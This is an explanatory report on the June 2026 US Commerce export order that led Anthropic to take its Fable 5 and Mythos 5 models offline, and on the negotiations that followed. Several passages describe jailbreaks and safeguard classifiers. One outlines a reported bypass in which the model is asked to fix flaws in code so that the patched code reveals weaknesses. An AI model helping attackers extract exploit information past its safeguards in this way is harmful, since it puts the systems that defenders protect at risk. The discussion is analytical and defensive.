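# How AI developers respond to urgent government demands

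## What can a government demand of an AI developer, and who answers?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, to keep every foreign national from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. The public did not get Fable 5 back until July 1.

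Governments ask many things of frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An urgent demand gives the company hours or days to fix, withhold or change something, often before the company and the government agree on what is wrong. Anthropic received one such demand by letter at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that both affected models were offline by 10 pm.

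### From a summons to an order

The mildest demand is a summons, in which a government asks a company only to explain itself. In February 2026, after a school shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's senior safety team to Ottawa (Reuters, *Canada summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after school shooting*, 2026). OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account the year before without telling the police. Ministers met the company on a Tuesday. By Thursday O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, had written back with a list of commitments, including a direct point of contact for Canadian police.

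A request to delay or limit a release goes further, because it costs the company sales. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff this was "not our preferred long term model", but went along with it. Smaller such requests attract less notice. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company to cut off one telecommunications firm's access to Mythos, and that Anthropic quickly did so.

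On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to allow the military unfettered use of Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he threatened the company with a "supply chain risk" designation, which bars a supplier's products from military work, and with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept particular contracts for national defence. Amodei replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede", as Fortune (2026) reported, and the Pentagon applied the designation.

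The strongest demand a government can make is a binding order. The Commerce order of June 12 required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of the letter.

In practice, requests and orders overlap. On June 12, officials moved within a day from asking Anthropic to act to ordering it to. News of the request to OpenAI came thirteen days later, when every developer had seen what a refusal might bring. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and denied that the administration was becoming more heavy-handed. That may well be true of the motive, but it does not make the request much easier to decline.

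Demands also differ in direction, and Anthropic met both directions within four months. Commerce wanted more protection around Fable 5. The Pentagon wanted less: it rejected Anthropic's two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement, and a senior defence official told Axios that the Defense Production Act could force the company to adapt Claude "without any safeguards". Engineers can answer a demand to add protections, and both sides can test the result. They have little to offer against a demand to remove them, since the company already knows how to comply and objects on principle. (Solomon's demand fits neither description. It concerned when OpenAI should tell the police about a user.)

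### Safeguards, classifiers and jailbreaks

Safeguards are protections a developer places around a model to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers: the company trains the model to decline dangerous requests, runs automated filters during each conversation, and reviews patterns of use to find abuse. These layers are partly separate from the model. Fable 5, which is for the general public, has heavy safeguards. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and it goes to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software.

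The automated filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they flag as dangerous. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless work. Anthropic made Fable 5's classifiers stricter than those in any earlier launch, and expected users to find this frustrating. Computer security requests are hard to classify because a programmer trying to repair flaws and a criminal trying to exploit them may type much the same thing.

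A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. No developer has yet built a model that resists all jailbreaks. The UK government's testers broke through the protections of every model they tried, according to MLex (2025), although this took them 40 times longer than it had two years earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic still thought perfect resistance was probably beyond any company. Some press accounts of that month's talks said officials insisted on guardrails that nobody can bypass. A developer cannot meet that demand by working harder, so the two sides have to agree on how bad a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. In June they had no common scale for judging this. Anthropic called the jailbreak behind the Commerce order narrow, but the government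 said it unlocked the more powerful model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

### Who answers for the company

The chief executive decides whether to release a model, withdraw it or refuse a government demand. Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum in person, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei on June 12, and Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick directly.

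Day-to-day dealings are handled by the policy chief, the executive who runs government relations, though the exact title varies. At Anthropic in June this was Sarah Heck, head of public policy. In August the company named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). A policy chief knows which office holds which power and what officials need to hear. The job can also include committing the company to changes that other staff must then build, as O'Leary's letter shows.

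Technical co-founders have both a working knowledge of the model and a founder's standing, a combination the policy chief usually lacks. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, joined Heck on the weekend calls after the order. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites one source who said that Brown could go through the model's behaviour line by line with government specialists. Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26 in a letter to Brown, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

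Safety staff include red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, and safeguards teams, which build its protections. Politico's *Anthropic Meets Trump Officials to Resolve AI Export Restrictions* (2026) reported that Anthropic sent the leaders of both teams and its lead security researcher to Washington. OpenAI kept technical experts there while the government tested GPT-5.6, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). These staff can tell officials what a reported bypass lets an attacker do and what ordinary users would lose if it were fixed, but executives decide whether to accept that loss.

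Lawyers work out whom an order covers. The June 12 ban applied even inside the United States, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export, under the "deemed export" standard. The ban therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and its foreign customers in the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed controls for checking users' nationality. A developer without such controls would have to cut off every user to comply with a similar ban.

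### Who makes the demand in Washington

In June, Lutnick used a power that the Commerce Department holds through its export control bureau. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026).

The same department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The government renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government, working through voluntary agreements and unclassified evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute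 (AISI) design documents, classifier scores, and versions of its models ranging from wholly unprotected to fully protected. AISI, a research body inside the UK science ministry, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading models before release. British testing is also voluntary, though the minister responsible has declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

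The White House Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cybersecurity policy across agencies. Its director, Sean Cairncross, is by statute the president's principal adviser on the subject. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) argued that Congress gave the office few powers, so its influence depends on how close the director is to the president. Frazier also noted that Cairncross had admitted to the Senate that he had no technical background in the field. ONCD was still one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, a request it could make without statutory power.

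Treasury does not directly oversee AI testing, but its secretary, Scott Bessent, became involved because of concern about attacks on banks. Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, took its researchers' jailbreak of Fable 5 to him. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*, Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's side thought Cairncross was too slow. A developer could therefore face two senior officials who disagreed about which of them was in charge.

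The National Security Agency, the Pentagon's signals intelligence arm, contributes classified knowledge of what attackers can do. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. White House staff mostly control access. The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped reopen contact with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, continued to advise from outside. The president outranks them all, and a US official told Axios that Lutnick made the June 12 call at the president's direction.

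The Pentagon itself is in a different position because it is a customer. It can cancel a contract or blacklist a supplier, and it knows what its operations use a model for. It can also depend on a supplier. In February, Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems, and one defence official said of Anthropic's staff, "we need them and we need them now".

### The June 2 executive order

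Ten days before the Commerce order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies sixty days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and set the threshold above which the NSA's director designates a model a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could ask whether its model meets the designation, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners jointly with the government. Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work, while Commerce is only consulted. The agencies completed the testing framework in August but have not published it.

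In section 3(c) of the executive order, Trump disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer limits only how section 3 may be read, and section 5 preserves departments' existing legal authority. Commerce claimed that one existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allowed it to require a licence. Whether the Act does so is disputed, but the executive order did not prevent Commerce from imposing the requirement.

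The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, and that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers stay out. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* makes a sharper criticism, that a model could stay inside a favoured circle indefinitely. The 30 days run before release to trusted partners, whom the order never defines, and the order sets no deadline for public access. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) identified another gap, that the order has no rule for a developer and a government that still disagree on day 31.

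### How the record was made

Very little of this happened in public. Anthropic's posts of June 12 and June 30 give a detailed technical account of the jailbreak and its repair. They are good evidence of what the company did and promised, but deserve more caution on how serious the jailbreak was, since Anthropic had customers to reassure and had filed papers to list its shares. The text of the Commerce order became public after copies reached Bloomberg and Reuters. Six days after the order, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) was still asking Lutnick, by letter, about this new use of export law.

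Reporting on the calls and meetings relies heavily on unnamed sources, who contradict one another on simple points. A source told Reuters that Cairncross joined the June 15 meeting with Anthropic, but The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* says Cairncross was absent. Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, while the government says Amazon and five other companies found the workaround. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* included Anthropic's denial that Amodei had been at a wellness retreat while officials were trying to make contact. Dates, wording and the hours of the shutdown are well established, but accounts of what people said on the calls and why they acted usually depend on which side the source is on.

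Statements on the record are rarer and more valuable, because others can hold the speaker to them. Kessler's testimony and O'Leary's letter are examples. The Pentagon dispute also went to court, where each side had to argue its case before a judge. By June, according to the Brennan Center's summary, a federal judge had concluded that the supply chain designation was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power.

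## Why did the first day of talks over Fable 5 end in an export order?

On June 12, 2026, officials wanted Fable 5 offline while they and Anthropic investigated a reported jailbreak. Amodei wanted to keep the model running during the investigation. Neither side changed its position, and by evening Anthropic had received the Commerce Department's export order. Both sides accept that outline but disagree about whether the government really asked before it issued the order and whether it had approved the model's release.

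### What the government knew before the launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday, June 9. According to the company, its own staff, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testing organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic conceded in its launch announcement, as Lawfare noted, that "it is likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". The company also began keeping customer data for 30 days so that staff could study any attacks that got through.

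Accounts from Anthropic's side differ on how clearly the government consented. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that the company had told the government several times about the planned date and that nobody objected. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters, in a story carried by Dawn, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment. Anthropic itself claims explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). None of these accounts names an official who gave approval or cites a document, so the first is the safest to rely on.

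However, on the night of the order, one official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Axios, *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Lawfare took this to mean a request before the launch, but it could equally describe Friday's request to withdraw the model after it was out. In Axios' fuller story the next day, officials mention only the Friday request.

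It was also unclear what approval would have looked like. The June 2 executive order was a week old at the launch, and the testing it called for did not yet exist. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case. Officials later accused the company of ignoring the order, and The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* pointed out that it had launched without waiting for the planned clearing house. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, answered that the new process was not due until July 31, so waiting would have meant holding back a finished model for more than seven weeks. That is a good reply, but it does not establish what counted as approval before then. Anthropic took the absence of an objection as permission, while officials seem to have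 seen the launch as a trial they could stop.

### Amazon's report

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the week of its launch and documented what they considered a way to bypass its safeguards and get information that an attacker could use. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Defenders make such requests every day, but an attacker might also make one and compare the repaired code with the original to find the weakness. Mowshowitz, who sets out this theory, thinks it would give the attacker little help.

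Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan, whose two sources familiar with Amazon also give the most detailed account of what happened next. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a previously scheduled call on an unrelated subject. The officials suggested taking it to Bessent, and Jassy spoke to him the same day. Jassy described the jailbreak but added that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all developers' frontier models. According to Mowshowitz's summary, however, the Financial Times reported that Jassy had raised only the broader concerns.

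No one has established who prompted the tests. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a person familiar with Amazon's discussions as saying that the company was responding to an administration request for feedback. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) found it unclear whether Amazon had acted on a request or on its own. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If the White House did make the request, officials were looking for weaknesses in Fable 5 within two days of a launch to which they had apparently not objected.

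At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, though none is named in these stories. A Reuters source also described Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns (Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*). These accounts are weaker than the government's claim, in Fox Business, that all six companies found the workaround. Calls from six companies about a single report would not corroborate it the way six independent discoveries would.

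### Friday, June 12

Cai and Haslett got most of their account of Friday from two administration officials and a senior White House official, and added a rebuttal from Anthropic's side after publication. The table combines their account with the other reports.

| Time (Eastern) | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, Cairncross, Wiles and other senior officials meet to discuss Fable 5 | Two officials, to Cai and Haslett |
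| About noon | The White House first asks for Amodei | One person close to Anthropic, to Cai and Haslett |
| 1 pm | The government calls Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down | One Anthropic source, to Axios; others confirm the 90 minutes but not the hour |
| By about 1:15 pm | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials | The person who gave the noon time |
| Afternoon | Amodei takes part in three calls with about half a dozen officials, Bessent, Cairncross and Lutnick among them | Two officials, to Cai and Haslett |
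| Before the letter | Lutnick tells Amodei that export controls are coming | One US official, to Axios |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce order arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| By about 10 pm | Users lose access | Axios; Herrera and Nolan |
| That night | Amodei calls Lutnick back | One US official, to Axios |

Only the end of the day is well documented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. Anyone with an account could see the models disappear. All accounts of what happened before 5:21 pm come from people with an interest in how the events are portrayed.

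Officials and Anthropic also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to find. Officials said the story of the wellness retreat came from Anthropic, which a company spokesperson denied on the record. The person close to Anthropic who supplied the noon time conceded that Amodei was out of reach for a while, but said the company had offered other senior leaders in the meantime. Another source told Fox Business that Anthropic's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. If these timings are roughly right, the delay cannot explain the order, because Lutnick's letter arrived about four hours after Amodei came to the phone. The delay may well have put officials in a worse mood for the later calls, though.

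### Ninety minutes, or hours of asking

The senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government turned to export controls only as "a last resort after begging them for hours". By this account, officials urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and work with the government on the weakness. Amodei asked for more time and information but would not commit to pulling the model. Only this official reported that Bessent told Amodei he was making a "bad decision".

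On Saturday, David Sacks gave the same account under his own name. In an X post reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, he wrote that the government had warned Anthropic of the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A named source is usually more valuable than an anonymous one, but Sacks may have been passing on what others told him. He was by then an outside adviser, and he is not among the seven participants in the calls whom Cai and Haslett list.

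People close to Anthropic deny that the White House asked at all. One of them told Cai and Haslett that it simply declared a 90-minute deadline, "with no details on the actual threat". *White House orders Anthropic to take down AI model Fable*, a Washington Post story by Duncan, De Vynck and colleagues, reports the same deadline and "scant details", citing two people familiar with the discussions. At least four outlets reported the 90-minute deadline. Some of them may share a source, but no official they quote denies the deadline.

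Both accounts could be partly true. A reader commenting on *The Once and Future Fable 2*, an earlier instalment of Mowshowitz's series, suggested that officials counted the first hours of discussion as begging and set the deadline only at the end, to force a decision. The times in the table suggest the reverse order. A deadline set at 1 pm expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the letter came. Officials probably opened with an ultimatum, let it lapse, and kept pressing Amodei through the afternoon. That would account for the hours of asking, but it would also mean that they threatened Anthropic first. This sequence does not fit an official's claim to Axios that the administration had talked to Anthropic "for hours early Friday", unless those talks were with someone other than Amodei.

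The accounts are harder to reconcile on when Amodei made his case. Officials say he argued and declined, and that they then imposed controls. An Anthropic source told Axios that Amodei and his colleagues spoke with the administration after it had told the company that export rules were coming. If so, he was appealing a decision officials had already made, and they heard the appeal as a refusal. Other officials' statements do little to settle the timing. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything", while a source close to the company said it never refused to resolve the issue. Both could be describing the same statement. An offer to investigate, but not to withdraw the model, might seem cooperative to the person making it and still sound like a refusal to an official who wanted the model down within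 90 minutes.

Anthropic's complaint that it had no warning is right in the narrow sense that no report describes the government raising the Fable 5 bypass with the company before Friday. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the technique. The White House also told Axios that it had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign company's access to Mythos, although a source close to Anthropic denied that there was any threat. Some officials had export controls in mind before Fable 5 was publicly released, as the National Security Agency's earlier push for emergency controls also suggests. This weakens the claim that the order was a "last resort".

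Anthropic wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but in the same statement it said it had reviewed a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. It also showed Amazon's report to an outside security expert. So by Friday night the company had something in writing, though apparently not from the government. It is less clear whether Amodei knew at 1 pm that this was the "national security threat" officials had in mind.

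### Narrow or universal

On the calls, Amodei maintained that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a jailbreak that would remove all the guardrails. The best argument for his position is that withdrawing Fable 5 would take a better tool away from defenders, while attackers could get the same help elsewhere that evening. Anthropic had checked the flaws that Fable 5 found in the demonstration, which were few, minor and already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could show the same level of ability. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security and the expert who saw Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions "normal defenders would ask".

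The argument also applies beyond Fable 5. Every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so a government that treated one as grounds for removing a model would have to remove every model on the market. Anthropic wrote that such a standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It had planned for narrow bypasses. Its strategy, which it called defence in depth, was to keep any single bypass narrow, make a universal one very hard to find, and use monitoring to catch and stop anyone who got through. On that view, Amazon had found the kind of gap that the other layers were meant to cover.

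Officials began from Anthropic's own warnings. In April the company had kept Mythos from the public because of the harm it could do in the wrong hands. Fable 5 was a model of the same class, so the case for selling it depended entirely on its safeguards. By their argument, once someone had shown a way around those safeguards, the company needed to prove the model safe again before anyone else used it. The demonstration had turned up only minor flaws, but this was limited reassurance because a tester can stop as soon as the bypass works, while an attacker would continue. Mowshowitz, who rejects the argument in this instance, illustrates it by saying that if a bear escapes from its cage and eats only two flowers, the keeper should still worry about the cage.

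Officials also could not check Amodei's reassurance in an afternoon, and it came from a company with a commercial reason to give it. They had Amazon's report and the National Security Agency's opinion of it, which a White House official said they regarded as "proof". Taking Fable 5 offline for a few days would have cost Anthropic money and annoyed its customers, but wrongly leaving it online might have led to attacks on the banks, which particularly concerned Bessent. The senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that colleagues had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb and were baffled that he would not take it down over a known vulnerability.

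Amodei's argument works well against a permanent recall, which is how Anthropic described the demand in its statement. It is much weaker against a pause of a few days, and the officials' argument supports only a pause. But Friday's demand did not look much like a pause. Anthropic says it came without technical details, and nobody who described the calls to reporters mentioned a date or a test for bringing the model back.

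Officials also wanted different things. Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would repair the flaw so that Fable 5 could return. The official who spoke to Axios on Friday night said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, perhaps for a few weeks. Even a perfect repair would not have met that condition. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests a further motive, citing one person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the White House never raised this in the talks over the jailbreak and the controls. According to Mowshowitz, The Verge later traced the claim to the incident some weeks earlier, so it is weak evidence about what drove the decision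 on June 12.

Mowshowitz thinks the government's technical claim was nonsense but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway, partly for political reasons and partly to set a precedent. A government may one day have a good reason for such a request, and he thinks companies should by then be in the habit of switching off first and arguing afterwards. This argument is persuasive, particularly when applied to a developer that had long said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments. Anthropic answered that such a power belongs in a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had a point, but no such statute existed on June 12. The company had to choose between a voluntary withdrawal whose terms it might have shaped and an order it could not shape.

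### Why a ban on foreigners shut out everyone

Lutnick's letter only required a licence and did not directly order Anthropic to switch anything off. The Harvard Law Review identifies the form as an "is informed" requirement, which Commerce can impose by writing to a single company. The form suited an official in a hurry, though whether its use here was lawful is a separate question.

Lutnick gave little explanation. Reuters, which saw a copy of his letter, reported that he cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true, because he named a type of danger but, as Anthropic complained, did not give specifics.

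Anthropic already kept its models from foreign adversaries, and it could have cut off the remaining users abroad by blocking other countries. But it could not identify foreigners living in the United States by their internet addresses. The company put the number of people with access in the hundreds of millions, far too many to license one at a time, and each foreign user it missed could have counted as a violation. Many of its own staff were foreign-born and needed the models for their work. With a few hours to comply, a complete shutdown was the only response Anthropic could be sure was lawful.

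Some of the losses had little to do with Amazon's finding. The reported bypass affected Fable 5, but the order also cut off access to Mythos 5 for organisations using it to defend software. Mowshowitz saw no reason for this even if the jailbreak was real, and pointed out that the ban also shut out AISI, one of the bodies that had tested Fable 5's safeguards. Officials may have been more concerned about the underlying model than the safeguards. One official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration.

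The shutdown seems to have been intended. Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. Mowshowitz cites similar confirmation in the Wall Street Journal. So the order was limited to foreign nationals because of the reach of export law, and officials used it to get the withdrawal that Amodei had declined to make that afternoon.

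In its statement that evening, Anthropic apologised to customers, said it would comply, and called the episode a misunderstanding. Amodei spent the weekend on the phone trying to have the order reversed. By Sunday the company's senior technical staff were in Washington.

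## Who negotiated for Anthropic, and did changing the negotiators matter?

Tom Brown, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's computing, and Sarah Heck, its head of public policy, spoke for the company on calls with Lutnick and Cairncross on Saturday, June 13, the day after the export order. Quartz, summarising the Wall Street Journal, does not list Amodei among those on the calls. Within two weeks, people involved were telling reporters that the talks had improved because Brown had replaced Amodei. At least one source denied that Amodei had been replaced.

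### The delegation

Several of the weekend's calls ran for hours, according to Politico. Brown and Heck had reached the officials who mattered most. Trump had personally authorised the restriction and picked Lutnick to coordinate the government's side, so Lutnick, who was on the phone with them, could relax the order. Bessent, who had played a leading part in Friday's argument with Amodei, was less involved.

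The company also sent three specialists to Washington. Logan Graham runs the Frontier Red Team, which evaluates and stress-tests Anthropic's models, and could describe what an attacker might do with the bypass. Nicholas Carlini, the lead security researcher, could judge how serious the flaws in Amazon's demonstration were. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards, was responsible for the protections that officials wanted changed. Graham had some practice explaining the problem to outsiders. In April he told Fox News that Anthropic wanted defenders to have Mythos "without the bad actors having access".

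They first met officials in person on Monday, June 15. The Commerce Department and Cairncross's office held the meetings, and staff including Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, led them. Anthropic presented its cybersecurity safeguards. Treasury did not attend. A senior White House official told Politico that a settlement would probably take more than a few days, but that a quicker one was "up to Anthropic".

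Politico describes more than one meeting that day, which may be why reports conflict on whether Cairncross attended. He could have attended the working-level meeting at Commerce, as the Reuters story in Dawn reports, and missed another. His presence would have signalled White House interest, but the discussion was technical and his staff could follow it without him.

The specialists continued the talks after that. A person close to the company told Reuters that technical staff had been in contact with officials virtually every day since Friday, and Semafor described the talks up to June 26 as intense and daily. One source told Axios that the government held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than a single technical problem would normally need. The National Security Agency and the White House science office took part, as did Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer.

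### Answering questions and making promises

Suppose an official asks whether Anthropic could block the kind of request that Amazon's researchers had made. Orr could explain what a stricter filter would catch and how much harmless work it would stop, but he could not decide on his own that hundreds of millions of users should put up with the extra refusals. Heck could take a promise to officials, but would first have to ask the engineers whether they could keep it. A technical founder can, in principle, explain the tradeoff and decide whether to accept it in one conversation, which saves time when a company's main product is offline.

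Brown's technical knowledge probably explains only part of his usefulness. Kahn (2026) points out in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* that Brown's job was securing enough computing capacity for the business. Graham and Orr worked much more closely on the safeguards in dispute. Brown had enough expertise to understand those safeguards, and he also had the standing of a founder, which Graham and Orr lacked.

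Lutnick's letters are the best evidence that officials treated Brown as someone who could bind the company. He addressed the June 12 order to Amodei, but two weeks later he wrote to Brown to relax it. In that second letter, he stated that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". A cabinet secretary would be unlikely to put such a commitment in a letter to someone he saw as a technical adviser.

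Heck's contribution is harder to judge because no published account describes what she said on the calls, but her background suited the problem. She had been a career diplomat and, during Trump's first term, had served on the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy across departments. In June the heads of several agencies had to approve Anthropic's changes, and did so gradually, according to a US official who spoke to Axios. A policy chief can find out who still objects and what would satisfy them, and can warn engineers when a technically sound answer will annoy officials.

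Neither negotiator could persuade the government's testers to accept a repair. According to the US official, Anthropic arrived wanting to show that it had already resolved everything and was only fine-tuning further changes. CAISI and the National Security Agency found those changes inadequate, and the engineers had to do more. Brown's promises about future releases also depended on Amodei, who as chief executive would have to honour them.

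### Amodei at the summit

While his specialists were meeting officials in Washington, Amodei went to the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. On June 17, he, Trump, Lutnick and Bessent attended a working lunch on AI with other heads of government and technology executives, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). That day, at least, Amodei was closer to the people who had imposed the order than anyone in the Washington delegation.

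At the lunch, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, jointly urged the leaders to support a US-led effort to govern AI through shared international rules. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei also asked for coordinated limits on chip exports to China and a common framework for controlling access to the most powerful models. This was a shrewd case to make in front of Trump because it put Washington in charge. French President Emmanuel Macron was more immediately concerned with European access to the models and discussed options with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

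No report establishes that Amodei negotiated over the order itself in Évian. Spokespeople for Trump and Anthropic did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what Trump and Amodei had discussed, but Trump told reporters after the meeting that the negotiations were "going fine" (Holland (2026), in *Trump says negotiations with Anthropic are ‘going fine’*).

Trump went further in an interview that Axios (2026) published on June 19. Asked whether he saw Anthropic or Amodei as a threat to national security, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." After the summit he thought Amodei was "nice" and "smart", and he said Amodei had responded "very quickly" and "very responsibly". But he left some threats in place. When the interviewer raised the Defense Production Act, he said he had the power to use "a lot of things" but was not sure he would have to.

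This doesn't fit well with the complaints of Trump's own officials, who had described Amodei as hard to reach and dismissive. Trump may have been thinking of Friday night, when Anthropic took both models offline within hours of receiving the letter, or he may simply have liked Amodei in person. Either way, his opinion of Anthropic improved after he met Amodei, whom others in the talks blamed for the trouble.

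### Did Brown replace Amodei?

The claim that changing the negotiators helped comes mainly from Wired. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic’s White House Negotiations Are Reportedly On Track*, summarised Wired's report for Gizmodo on June 24. According to the report, the talks had gone badly, at least partly because of Amodei, and were improving now that he had left them. An anonymous person involved in the calls said that Brown was "not being a weirdo like Dario and can actually engage". Wired's sources also thought Amodei was a poor listener. Pearl also compares the two men's speaking styles, but uses videos found online, which are not evidence of how either man behaved on the calls.

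Other reporters heard a milder version. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Amodei had taken a "hands-off role" and that this had helped reduce friction (Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Kahn wrote that Amodei let other executives take the lead after the first calls, and that the company hoped to make the conflict less personal. But a source told Axios there was never a moment when Amodei "stepped offstage and someone else replaced him".

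These accounts are compatible if Amodei stopped speaking to officials but still made the decisions. It would look to officials as if he had been replaced, while people inside the company would see a deputy carrying out his instructions.

The dates make it hard to argue that changing negotiators improved the talks much. Brown was on the phone the day after the order, so any bad period before he arrived can have lasted little more than a day. The first meetings in Washington still ended without a deal. Brown had been negotiating for almost two weeks before Lutnick relaxed anything, and Fable 5 took even longer.

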